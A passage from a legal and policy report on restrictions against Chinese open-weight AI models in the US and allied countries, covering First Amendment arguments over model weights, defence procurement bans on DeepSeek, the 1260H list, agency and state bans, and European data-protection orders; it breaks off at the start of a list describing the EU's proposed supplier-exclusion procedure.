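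Just Security recommends this route to companies that think a Chinese developer has stolen from them. It probably would not block downloads of model weights, which enter the country as digital files. In *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's power covers only physical articles. The case concerned a firm that designed dental aligners in Pakistan and sent the digital files to Texas for printing. The commission might still exclude a robot or a server imported with a Chinese model installed.

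### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

American publishers and users barred from publishing or downloading a model could also argue that the ban violated their First Amendment right to free speech, which includes the right to receive speech from abroad. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office delivered foreign communist propaganda only to Americans who asked for it. Moonshot itself could not easily make a First Amendment argument. In a March brief in another sanctions case, the U.S. government (2026) cited the Supreme Court's rule that foreign citizens outside US territory have no constitutional rights.

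The argument that software is speech comes from legal fights over encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish a paper about it or its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. The trial court held that both were speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999 but declined to decide about object code, the translation into ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the dispute ended before it could, so the most famous ruling that code is speech is not binding precedent.

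Two later rulings do have legal force. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights fall outside First Amendment protection. He reasons that programmers read each other's source code, but even an expert can't read billions of parameters, which mostly serve to tell a machine what to do. He answers the claim that weights convey information about the model with an older analogy from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, that handing someone a padlock shows them how it works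 but doesn't make the padlock speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, also compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, though they think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train and run a model. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, describe sharing weights as conduct.

Civil-liberties groups disagree. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) told the Commerce Department that the First Amendment may limit what the department can do about open models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that free expression depends on access to software tools and that limits on AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption.

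The two camps partly address different questions. Rozenshtein asks whether a person who uploads weights is saying something, and answers persuasively. EFF focuses more on what people lose when they can't use a model to write, research or program. Rozenshtein accepts that this loss could matter, since the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. But he replies that most people use models through the cloud and don't need the weights. That reply would be weaker against a law that also banned cloud access to the same model, although the government could still point to the many other models on the market.

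Even if a court found that a ban restricted speech, the government could win by showing that the ban served an important interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, on the ground that the app collected data from some 170 million Americans. The same reasoning could support a ban on DeepSeek's own app, but not on self-hosted K3, which sends no data to Moonshot. To ban self-hosted K3, the government would need to show some other danger, such as a backdoor. A rule against commercial hosting would be easier to defend than one that punished individuals for downloading a model.

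### What officials proposed

The most sweeping proposal was a bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1. It would have banned importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, the bill would have made downloading R1 a crime. As an act of Congress, it could have overridden the exemption for informational materials, but it would still have been subject to the First Amendment.

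Administration officials worked on narrower measures during 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department circulated draft rules that summer to restrict Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers. The White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Security officials considered an advisory to discourage companies from using the models. Colleagues who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all of these plans and another to put several developers on the Entity List.

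Kimi K3 revived the debate in July 2026. Senior officials discussed sanctions, blacklisting and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times. Just Security adds to this list an emergency declaration under IEEPA, compulsory disclosure, warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and what it calls the "puzzling idea" of export controls on imports. The administration backed off after the technology industry protested. In August the White House finished a framework for testing powerful models before release. The framework is voluntary and expressly exempts open models once they are public, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

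| Proposal | Whom it would have restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban (January 2025) | Anyone who imports Chinese AI, apparently including downloaders | Not law; lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027 |
| Commerce supply-chain rules (summer 2025) | Probably hosts and users | Officials killed the draft; Commerce has issued no such rule since |
| Security guarantee and liability for hosts (2025) | American companies that host Chinese models | Officials killed it; no order has followed |
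| Security advisory (2025) and warning letters (July 2026) | Nobody directly; meant to discourage users | Officials killed the 2025 plan; the September 2026 advisory on distillation gives its advice to American developers |
| Sanctions for theft (July 2026) | Anyone who deals with the developers | None against the six main developers |
| Ban on cloud companies' dealings with the developers (July 2026) | American cloud companies | Shelved after the industry's protests |
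| IEEPA emergency over Chinese models (July 2026) | Anyone in a commercial transaction involving one | No declaration |

The government has done more to restrict its own purchases. In October it told civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, a move China's commerce ministry condemned as overstretching national security (*China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, Beijing Review, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general commercial ban as of mid-October. The bills it describes, which were then before Congress, also dealt with government use.

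### Enforcing a ban on files that people already have

The government can switch off a closed model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). It could do this because the models ran only on servers it controlled.

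No company controls K3 in that way, because anyone has been able to copy its weights since late July, and a copy from a file-sharing network works as well as one from Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that a company can run such a model in a data centre with no outside connection, where regulators have little way of seeing it. Fine-tuning and compression make the model even harder to recognise. If the Ohio firm from the earlier example kept selling ContractReader, an inspector would first have to work out that it was a Qwen model.

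A ban would therefore have to work through businesses that the government can find. The large American cloud providers are the easiest to regulate because they are few, advertise models by name, and have too much to lose to ignore an order. They could stop offering K3 as a ready-made service within days. It would be much harder for them to stop a customer from renting a bare server and loading K3 onto it, unless the government required them to inspect what their customers run.

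The model repository Hugging Face could take down the developers' official pages, but it would also have to find the many derivatives that carry other names. Foreign sites, including Alibaba's repository ModelScope, would still offer the files, so a takedown would deter casual users but not a determined engineer.

Large companies that build on the models would mostly comply with a ban, because they answer to auditors, regulators and lawyers. One such company is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which uses GLM-5.2 and Kimi, according to its chief executive. Such companies may stop using the models before any ban. One person familiar with the government's discussions told Axios that procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure were already working in a way that was "slower and more durable". Small firms and individuals could keep using the models with little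 chance of being caught, and a ban would give them a reason to hide where their models came from.

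## Bans on Chinese models in US government and contracting

The US government has restricted Chinese models most in its own offices and contracts, because a customer can turn down a product for reasons that would never justify banning it for everyone else. DeepSeek is the only one of the six main developers whose models Congress has banned by name. The others come under purchasing rules that Congress wrote mainly for sellers, which are a poor fit for models that anyone can download for free.

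### The ban on DeepSeek in defence work

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, Congress's annual defence policy law, gave the defence department 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. The president signed the act on 18 December 2025. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that backs it. It also covers AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. A start-up that took a small investment from High Flyer would therefore fall under the ban even if it had no connection to DeepSeek.

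Contractors may not use covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract" with the department. An engineer at an aerospace firm may not ask a DeepSeek model to write code for a navy project, but may use the same model on work for an airline. The ban applies to anything DeepSeek developed, so running V4.1-Flash on a disconnected server for the navy project breaks the law just as using DeepSeek's own chatbot does.

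Section 1532 is less strict with other Chinese developers. It told the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance to remove AI developed by a "covered artificial intelligence company" if the Secretary finds that the AI poses a risk to national security. If the Secretary issues that guidance, contractors must stop using the AI in their defence work too. A company belongs to this category if any of the following is true:

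- It is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
- One of those countries has ownership, control or influence over it that nobody has mitigated.
- It appears on the 1260H list, the defence department's list of Chinese military companies.
- It appears on the Consolidated Screening List, a Commerce Department compilation of blacklists that includes the Entity List.

All six main developers appear to qualify. The lists matter most for a group like Alibaba, which registered its parent company in the Cayman Islands and could dispute that it is "domiciled" in China.

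Section 1532 bans DeepSeek but makes guidance on other developers optional. A defence contractor that uses Qwen or Kimi breaks this law only if the Secretary has issued guidance that covers the model. The section doesn't require the Secretary to publish the guidance, so a careful contractor would ask the contracting officer, who manages its contract, whether any guidance covers the model. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* summarises the section as prohibiting systems from all four countries, which the text doesn't support.

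The Secretary can waive either ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis that national security requires, for counterterrorism and other military operations, or for "mission critical functions". Researchers who want to search a DeepSeek model for backdoors on a defence department system therefore need a waiver. The "mission critical functions" ground could cover a great deal. Section 1532 sets no time limit on waivers, and although the Secretary must act to reduce the risk, the Secretary decides which steps are necessary. By contrast, the department's waivers for Huawei equipment in nuclear and homeland defence systems last only one year, and the Secretary must certify to Congress that the department is removing the equipment.

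The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, has rewritten its contracting rules on Chinese suppliers through a class deviation, a memo that changes the rules without waiting for a full rulemaking. The July 2026 version, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), lists six laws that its section on Chinese military companies implements. Section 1532 is not among them, but the omission doesn't suspend the ban on DeepSeek, because Congress addressed the ban to contractors directly.

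AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* records a separate ban for the intelligence agencies in the same defence act. The act gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to develop initial standards for keeping DeepSeek off the agencies' national security systems. The ban applies to a "covered application", a phrase Congress had used to ban TikTok from government phones. The phrase fits DeepSeek's app and hosted service more easily than downloaded weights. This makes little difference in practice, because several of the largest intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, belong to the defence department and must also follow section 1532.

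### The list of Chinese military companies

The 1260H list is named after the section of the defence act for fiscal year 2021 that requires the department to publish it every year until the end of 2030. A company qualifies if it does commercial business, operates directly or indirectly in the United States, and is connected to the Chinese state in one of two ways. Either it is owned by, controlled by or affiliated with the military or certain government bodies, or it is a "military-civil fusion contributor", a civilian company that supports China's defence industry.

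Those words suggest closer military ties than the department must show. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the grounds for each listing, usually in a sentence or two. The department lists Alibaba for its affiliation with the industry ministry and its indirect affiliation with the agency that manages the state's shareholdings. The entry mentions neither Qwen nor any work for the army. For other companies, the department relies on a "Little Giant" award, which the Chinese government gives to promising smaller firms. Thousands of companies hold that award, so the department could list many more.

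The Pentagon expanded its 1260H list from 134 companies to 188 in June 2026, according to Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List* and The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. It had announced a nearly identical list on 13 February and then withdrawn it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes. Alibaba is the only one of the six main developers on the June list, which also includes other AI developers, among them Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, CloudWalk and Yitu. The list omits Zhipu, although it was already on the Entity List for helping the Chinese military.

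Courts have begun to question the evidence for 1260H listings. In August 2026 an appeals court saw merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that the unclassified record did not show a contribution to China's defence industry, and told the lower court to reconsider the case. In the same month the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction blocking its listing. Alibaba sued in June and is still challenging its listing, according to *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). If Alibaba wins, the purchasing bans attached to the 1260H list will no longer apply to it, even though its Qwen models will be the same.

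### What the listing stops the Pentagon from buying

Section 1260H only requires the department to publish names. Congress added consequences in later laws, as WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains. The most important is section 805 of the defence act for fiscal year 2024. Since 30 June 2026 it has barred the department from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed companies or companies they control. From 30 June 2027 it will also restrict purchases of listed companies' products and services through third parties.

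The ban on direct contracts changes little for AI. Few of the listed companies sold to the Pentagon, and Cleary Gottlieb expects the ban's immediate effect to be limited (*Department of Defense adds major technology automotive and biotechnology firms*, 2026). The ban would stop an army unit from buying access to Alibaba's hosted Qwen service. But an army programmer who downloads Qwen's weights for free doesn't sign a procurement contract with Alibaba, so the ban doesn't seem to cover the download.

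The contracting rule covers more companies than the 1260H list. Its definition of a "Chinese military company" includes Chinese companies on the Entity List or on a Treasury list of companies in which Americans may not invest, along with their affiliates. The legal alert *DFARS Class Deviation Implements Prohibition on Contracting with Lobbyists* also notes this wider definition. If Zhipu operates in the United States, its Entity List designation means that the Pentagon should treat it as a Chinese military company when awarding contracts, which is a reason not to buy from it.

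The ban on indirect purchases could matter much more, because Chinese models usually reach the government inside other companies' products. The Department of War has not yet written the rule for it. It described the June version of its memo as implementing only "part of section 805", and the July version has a blank paragraph marked "[Reserved]" after the ban on direct contracts. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *DoD expands the Section 1260H Chinese military companies list* (2026) already advises contractors to check that they don't procure goods or services from listed companies, but a search of purchasing records would miss a downloaded model because nobody paid for it.

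Another law bars the Pentagon from awarding contracts to a company that hires a lobbyist who also works for a company on the 1260H list. The rule does not restrict which models a contractor uses, but it quickly affected lobbying. A source told Baptista and Chen that Alibaba fired dozens of its Washington lobbyists after the June listing. On 26 October a federal judge barred the government from denying contracts to companies for using a firm that lobbies for Alibaba. Alibaba remains on the list, and the July memo had already instructed contracting officers to keep treating it as a Chinese military company for all purposes except the lobbying rule.

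### Orders that exclude a supplier

Two other laws let officials exclude a supplier without Congress naming it. The defence department's power under one of them covers only national security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command and weapons, and not routine payroll, finance or logistics software. The department defines the risk as the possibility that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a system. This definition is closer to the fear of a backdoor than anything in the 1260H criteria.

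To use the power, the Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service needs a joint recommendation from the department's procurement chief and its chief information officer, based on an intelligence assessment. The official must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must notify Congress. The official can then reject a bidder or tell a contractor not to use a particular subcontractor. If the official decides that national security requires keeping the reasons secret, nobody can challenge the exclusion in a bid protest.

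The power covers software and services, so it could block the purchase of a hosted model or of a program that contains a model's weights. But it works by excluding a "source" from a contract or subcontract, and Alibaba is not a bidder or subcontractor when an American company downloads Qwen. The department would probably have to exclude the American company that sells the program, or bar Chinese models in the contract.

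The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. Each can order the agencies under their authority to exclude a supplier or product, or to remove products already in use. Homeland Security's orders can apply to all civilian agencies. An order can cover cloud services and software embedded in another product, so it could reach an app, a hosted service or downloaded weights. Contractors have to check a government website for new orders and report any banned product they find in their work.

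Officials were slow to use this law. The first public order, in September 2025, concerned Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup software, in intelligence work. Probably no order had barred Chinese models from all federal contracts by November 2026, because two House committees recommended such a bar that month.

### Agency and state bans

Most agencies that acted against DeepSeek in early 2025 told their staff not to use it. The Navy told its staff in January, within days of R1's release, not to download the model or use it in any way. At the end of that month, NASA barred DeepSeek's products from its devices and networks and from any work with its data. Parts of the Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from government devices by March. These instructions applied to staff and their equipment, and bound contractors only where their contracts or terms of network access required it.

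The administration's October 2026 instruction to civilian agencies applies to all Chinese AI, not just DeepSeek. An agency that runs Qwen on its own server is using Chinese AI, so the instruction, read naturally, covers model weights as well as apps. The instruction is less clear about American products that contain a modified Chinese model.

The states mostly banned apps. Texas was the first. On 31 January 2025, Governor Greg Abbott barred DeepSeek and several Chinese social media and stock-trading apps from government devices. New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state devices and networks in February. Kansas passed a law that year against "artificial intelligence platforms of concern", a term that covers DeepSeek and AI that a country of concern controls.

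An app ban is easy to enforce, because a state's technology office can block the download and the web address. It also addresses the clearest risk, that an employee will paste confidential records into a Chinese company's service. But it wouldn't stop a state agency from subscribing to an American product that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in Ohio. The Kansas law could reach further, depending on what it means for a foreign government to "control" a model. The Chinese government has no control over a copy of the weights on an American server, even though it may have power over DeepSeek.

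### Measures before Congress

Two bills from 2025 would extend the restrictions to the whole executive branch. Neither had become law by early December 2026, and both will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The narrower bill is the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, which members of both parties introduced in February 2025. It would require agencies to remove DeepSeek's app or service, and any High Flyer successor, from their technology. Like the TikTok law it imitates, it includes exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. The 2026 defence act already does most of this for the military and intelligence agencies, so the bill would mainly turn the civilian agencies' existing instructions into law.

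The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would apply to every developer from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The council of agencies that oversees supply-chain exclusions would publish and update a list of these developers' AI. Agencies could not buy or use anything on the list without an exception, such as one for research or a critical mission. Because the bill covers AI models in general, it would apply to weights as well as apps. A public list would also spare contractors some guesswork if the council decided whether to include derivatives.

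The defence act for fiscal year 2027 is more likely to pass, because Congress enacts one every year. The House bill, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), dates from May, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill of the same title (2026) dates from June. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared the committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December lawmakers were still negotiating whether to add stricter chip controls, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026). Until both chambers agree on a text, contractors have to plan around the fiscal year 2026 act.

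The most far-reaching proposal comes from a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their Republican chairmen want the government to bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The recommendation is not binding. The infrastructure ban would extend well beyond procurement, since private companies run most American power grids, pipelines and water systems.

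The chairmen argue that Congress waited too long to act on equipment from the telecoms manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove because companies can build a model into other products under a new name. They are probably right that the models will be harder to find. But replacing a model is often easier than replacing a radio on a tower, because it doesn't require new hardware, though testing and adjusting the product can take months.

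The Institute for Law & AI also compares the DeepSeek ban with the Huawei ban, which Congress enacted in the 2019 defence act. The Huawei ban was much stricter on contractors because it barred agencies from contracting with a company that used Huawei equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even one unrelated to its government work. Under section 1532, a contractor may keep using DeepSeek for its other customers.

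### A contractor with Qwen inside its product

Suppose a company in Virginia sells the army a program for reviewing insurance documents. The program runs on the army's own servers and relies on ContractReader, the model that the Ohio firm in the earlier example made by fine-tuning Qwen. The Virginia company has never dealt with Alibaba.

| Rule | Does it stop the sale? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, ban on DeepSeek | No | Neither DeepSeek nor High Flyer developed Qwen or ContractReader |
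| Section 1532, optional guidance | Only if the Secretary's guidance covers Alibaba's AI | Even then, the answer depends on who "developed" ContractReader |
| Section 6604, intelligence systems | No | It covers DeepSeek |
| Section 805, direct contracts | No | The army's contract is with the Virginia company |
| Section 805, indirect purchases from 30 June 2027 | Probably not | ContractReader looks like an exempt component, but the department hasn't written the rule |
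| Ban on shared lobbyists | No | It doesn't depend on which models a contractor uses |
| Supply-chain exclusion | Only after an official acts | An order could name Alibaba's models, the Ohio firm or the finished program |
| October 2026 instruction | Not for the army | A civilian customer might refuse the program as Chinese AI |
| Texas, New York and Virginia bans | No | They cover DeepSeek and other named apps on state equipment |
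| No Adversarial AI Act, if passed | Possibly | The list would have to include Qwen and its derivatives |
| House chairmen's recommendation, if adopted | Probably | It aims to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work |

The contractor can therefore probably make the sale in December 2026, unless the Secretary has issued guidance on Alibaba or the contract has its own terms on Chinese AI. Whether it can do so after June 2027 depends largely on whether the model counts as a "component". The department's rule exempts components from the ban on direct contracts, and the exemption in section 805 appears to cover indirect purchases too. US procurement law defines a component as an item supplied to the government as part of a larger item. A model delivered inside a program fits that definition well. If the contractor kept ContractReader on its own servers and let the army use it over the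 internet, the army would receive only the answers, and it would be harder to call the model an item supplied to the government.

The optional guidance raises a different problem because Section 1532 applies to AI "developed by" a company without defining that phrase. The Ohio firm could argue that it developed ContractReader, since it chose the training examples, did the final training and published the model. The army could answer that the firm only adjusted an existing model, for which Alibaba had supplied nearly all of the computing and data.

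The same question matters more for models based on DeepSeek, because the DeepSeek ban is already in force. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. If only the last company to train a model counts as its developer, R1 1776 is an American model and defence contractors may use it. But then anyone could escape the ban by fine-tuning a DeepSeek model for a few hours and renaming it, which Congress is very unlikely to have intended.

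Counting only the company that trained the original weights as the developer produces an equally strange result. Meta would be the developer of the small R1 models that DeepSeek built on Llama and released, so the ban on DeepSeek would not cover them.

The most sensible reading is that a model counts as DeepSeek's if DeepSeek did a substantial part of its training, no matter who worked on it before or after. That would cover R1 1776 and the small Llama versions. It would also fit the purpose of the law, because a flaw or hidden behaviour that DeepSeek put into the weights could survive later fine-tuning. Under the optional guidance, the same reading would make ContractReader an Alibaba model.

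Even this reading leaves difficult cases. An American company might merge a DeepSeek model with two others, or train its own model on a DeepSeek model's answers. The model trained on those answers contains none of DeepSeek's weights, so it is hard to call it DeepSeek's AI, though it may behave similarly in some ways. The word "successor" in section 1532 doesn't help much, because it refers to successor AI "developed by" DeepSeek, which most naturally means DeepSeek's own later models.

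Congress avoided some of this trouble with Huawei by asking whether a system used the company's equipment as "a substantial or essential component". A similar test for AI would be whether a product depends on a listed developer's weights, however many companies had since changed them. Lawyers would still argue about what counted as substantial, but they would no longer have to identify a single developer.

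Until Congress or the department settles the point, contractors have to judge for themselves. The law firm Freshfields advises them to look into the origins and ownership of the AI they use. The Virginia company would have to ask its supplier which model ContractReader was built from, and the supplier may not know.

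## Restrictions in Europe and other allied countries

Restrictions in allied countries mostly apply to DeepSeek's app and online services. The Czech government and at least two Australian states explicitly allow their staff to run downloaded DeepSeek models, while the US ban on DeepSeek in defence work forbids this. Nearly all of the allied restrictions name only DeepSeek, so they don't cover Qwen, Kimi or GLM.

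### Data protection orders

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted within days of R1's release, according to its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). On 28 January 2025, it asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek service how they handled personal data. They answered that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) did not apply to them. But the Garante found that the website still worked and that registered users could still log in. The GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU, so on 30 January the Garante ordered the companies to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

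The authority found that the companies behind DeepSeek had breached seven GDPR articles. DeepSeek's privacy policy was available only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data. The companies had no representative in the EU and stored users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires.

The order proved hard to enforce because DeepSeek has no office in Europe. Italian law requires internet providers to block illegal betting and pirated material, but Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the law had no equivalent rule for privacy violations. The authority therefore looked to the communications regulator for help, or to parliament for a new law.

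In May 2025 the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending personal data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it. Under the GDPR, a company can normally send personal data outside the EU only if the EU has decided that the destination protects data adequately or if the company provides equivalent safeguards itself. The EU has made no such decision for China, and DeepSeek could not convince the commissioner that it provided such safeguards. Chinese authorities have extensive access to companies' data, and users lack effective legal remedies there.

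When DeepSeek did not comply, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google on 27 June as illegal content, using a procedure in the EU's Digital Services Act. The two companies had to review the notice but could decide what to do. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* describes such notices as non-binding and questions whether app stores should judge complicated disputes about data transfers. DeepSeek's website would have remained available even if the app had been removed.

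The Dutch regulator only warned the public, citing "serious concerns" about DeepSeek's privacy policies, according to Silicon UK's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek Over Data Concerns*. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025 on the privacy regulator's advice and restored them in late April, after revising its privacy policy. A company can sometimes end a data protection dispute by changing its conduct. DeepSeek would find it harder to satisfy the Berlin commissioner, who objects to Chinese law itself, unless it kept Europeans' data out of China.

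None of these measures restricts a self-hosted copy. Suppose a hospital in Milan downloads V4.1-Flash and uses it to summarise patients' records on its own server. DeepSeek receives nothing, and the Italian order covers only processing "in the context of the DeepSeek service". The hospital decides how to use the records, so under the GDPR it must protect them and have a legal basis for using them, as it would with an American model. But if it bought a product that sent the records to DeepSeek's API, it would have the same problem as the app's users.

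Data protection law could still affect the weights, because models sometimes memorise personal details from their training data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It also expects organisations that deploy a model to consider whether the developer trained it unlawfully. These points apply to models from any country, and the Italian and Berlin regulators did not raise them against DeepSeek.

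### Bans on government use

Australia banned DeepSeek from federal government systems on 4 February 2025. The order requires agencies to block DeepSeek's "products, applications and web services" and remove any they find (Department of Home Affairs, *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*). The Home Affairs secretary cited the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could demand it (InnovationAus, *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*). The order binds "non-corporate Commonwealth entities" (AFP, *Australia bans DeepSeek AI program on govt devices*, 2025). These are essentially federal departments and agencies, and exclude bodies such as the national broadcaster and Australia Post.

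South Australia and Victoria then issued matching rules for their own agencies. The South Australian rules and Victoria's *Administrative Guideline* use the same definition of DeepSeek's products, which covers everything the company supplies "directly or indirectly". It excludes open-source language models if the entire codebase is open to inspection, the model runs locally on a government system, and the agency takes appropriate precautions. Both states based their rules on the federal order, so the shared wording probably comes from it. If so, federal agencies may run local copies too.

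By "entire codebase", the drafters presumably meant the code that runs the model. If the the term included everything used in training, which DeepSeek doesn't publish, the exemption would cover none of its models. Reviewers can check the code to see whether the software contacts a server in China, but they can't tell from it how the model will behave, because that depends mostly on the weights.

The condition about local use excludes some arrangements that keep data away from China. A South Australian agency may run R1 on its own server. But if it subscribes to a version hosted by an American cloud company, the model isn't running on a government system, and the agency would have to argue that DeepSeek does not "indirectly" supply a service built on its weights.

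In October 2025 the Australian government put DeepSeek on a list of banned technology, along with TikTok and Kaspersky. Federal agencies had to remove the listed products by 31 October, although they can seek exemptions for purposes such as law enforcement (Cyber Daily's *Home Affairs updates Protective Security Policy Framework* (2025)). iTnews' *Home Affairs streamlines risk vetting for gov tech suppliers* describes the banned item as an AI product built on DeepSeek's open-source model, which probably means DeepSeek's own chatbot rather than other companies' derivatives.

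An Australian order from July 2024 may matter more for other Chinese models. It requires federal agencies to look for signs of foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy and maintain technology, and to manage the risk. It names no company and bans nothing outright, so an agency could still buy a product built on Qwen after assessing it.

The Czech Republic made the most detailed public case against DeepSeek. On 9 July 2025, the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, signed its *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), which covers the company's apps, website and API on devices connected to critical infrastructure and other important information systems. The warning requires organisations that run those systems to rate the threat as "High" in their risk assessments and respond accordingly, but it does not ban the products. The same day, the government banned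 them from all state-owned devices used in public administration and gave ministries 30 days to comply (NÚKIB, 2025).

Both measures exempt DeepSeek's open-source models if their full source code is public, they run locally, and they cannot communicate with DeepSeek's servers. The exemption follows from NÚKIB's reasons, which mostly concern data. The agency argues that Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to help the intelligence services. It cites 2021 Chinese rules that require technology companies to report security flaws to a ministry within two days and forbid them to tell foreign organisations. It also notes that hackers linked to Chinese intelligence have attacked a Czech foreign ministry network since 2022.

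The technical evidence concerns DeepSeek's apps and servers. The iPhone app sent some data unencrypted and used outdated encryption, with the keys written into the program. DeepSeek also left a database open on the internet that contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories. An organisation that runs the weights on its own disconnected server avoids these problems.

The agency also discussed censorship, but as background rather than as a ground for its warning. It found that DeepSeek's products refuse to discuss the events in Tiananmen Square and repeat the Communist Party's position on Taiwan, and it expected this slant to spread into other companies' products. Self-hosting doesn't necessarily remove the censorship, because at least some of it was in R1's weights, which is why Perplexity retrained them to make R1 1776.

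In September 2025 the agency issued a broader warning about sending data to China or to entities based there, and about letting those entities administer equipment remotely (NÚKIB (2025)). The warning isn't limited to named companies, so it is relevant to the hosted services of Moonshot and Alibaba as well as DeepSeek's. It gives no reason to avoid a self-hosted copy of their models that sends nothing out.

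Taiwan acted before either country. On 31 January 2025 its Ministry of Digital Affairs barred government agencies and critical infrastructure from using DeepSeek's products, because data might leak abroad. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Affairs adopted order blocking use of DeepSeek products* mentions no exemption for local copies, so the ban may also apply to agencies that run the weights themselves.

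Belgium banned the "DeepSeek AI system" from its federal services in September 2025, after asking them to list all the AI tools they used. It cited the risk to data sent to DeepSeek, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister for Government Modernisation adopted circular banning the use of DeepSeek*. That risk doesn't arise when a copy of the model runs without a connection to DeepSeek, but the term "AI system" could still cover such a copy.

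Canada, Denmark, Norway and India had also taken measures against DeepSeek by April 2025, according to NÚKIB. Most countries on its list restricted DeepSeek on government employees' devices. Britain was not on the list.

### The EU's plan for high-risk suppliers

On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act, usually called CSA2, that would create a common EU procedure for excluding risky technology suppliers. It covers suppliers to telecoms networks, data centres, cloud services, connected devices and social media. The proposal names no companies, but officials acknowledged that it grew out of concerns about Chinese groups such as Huawei (Armangau (2026)).

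As the Commission first proposed it, the procedure had four steps:

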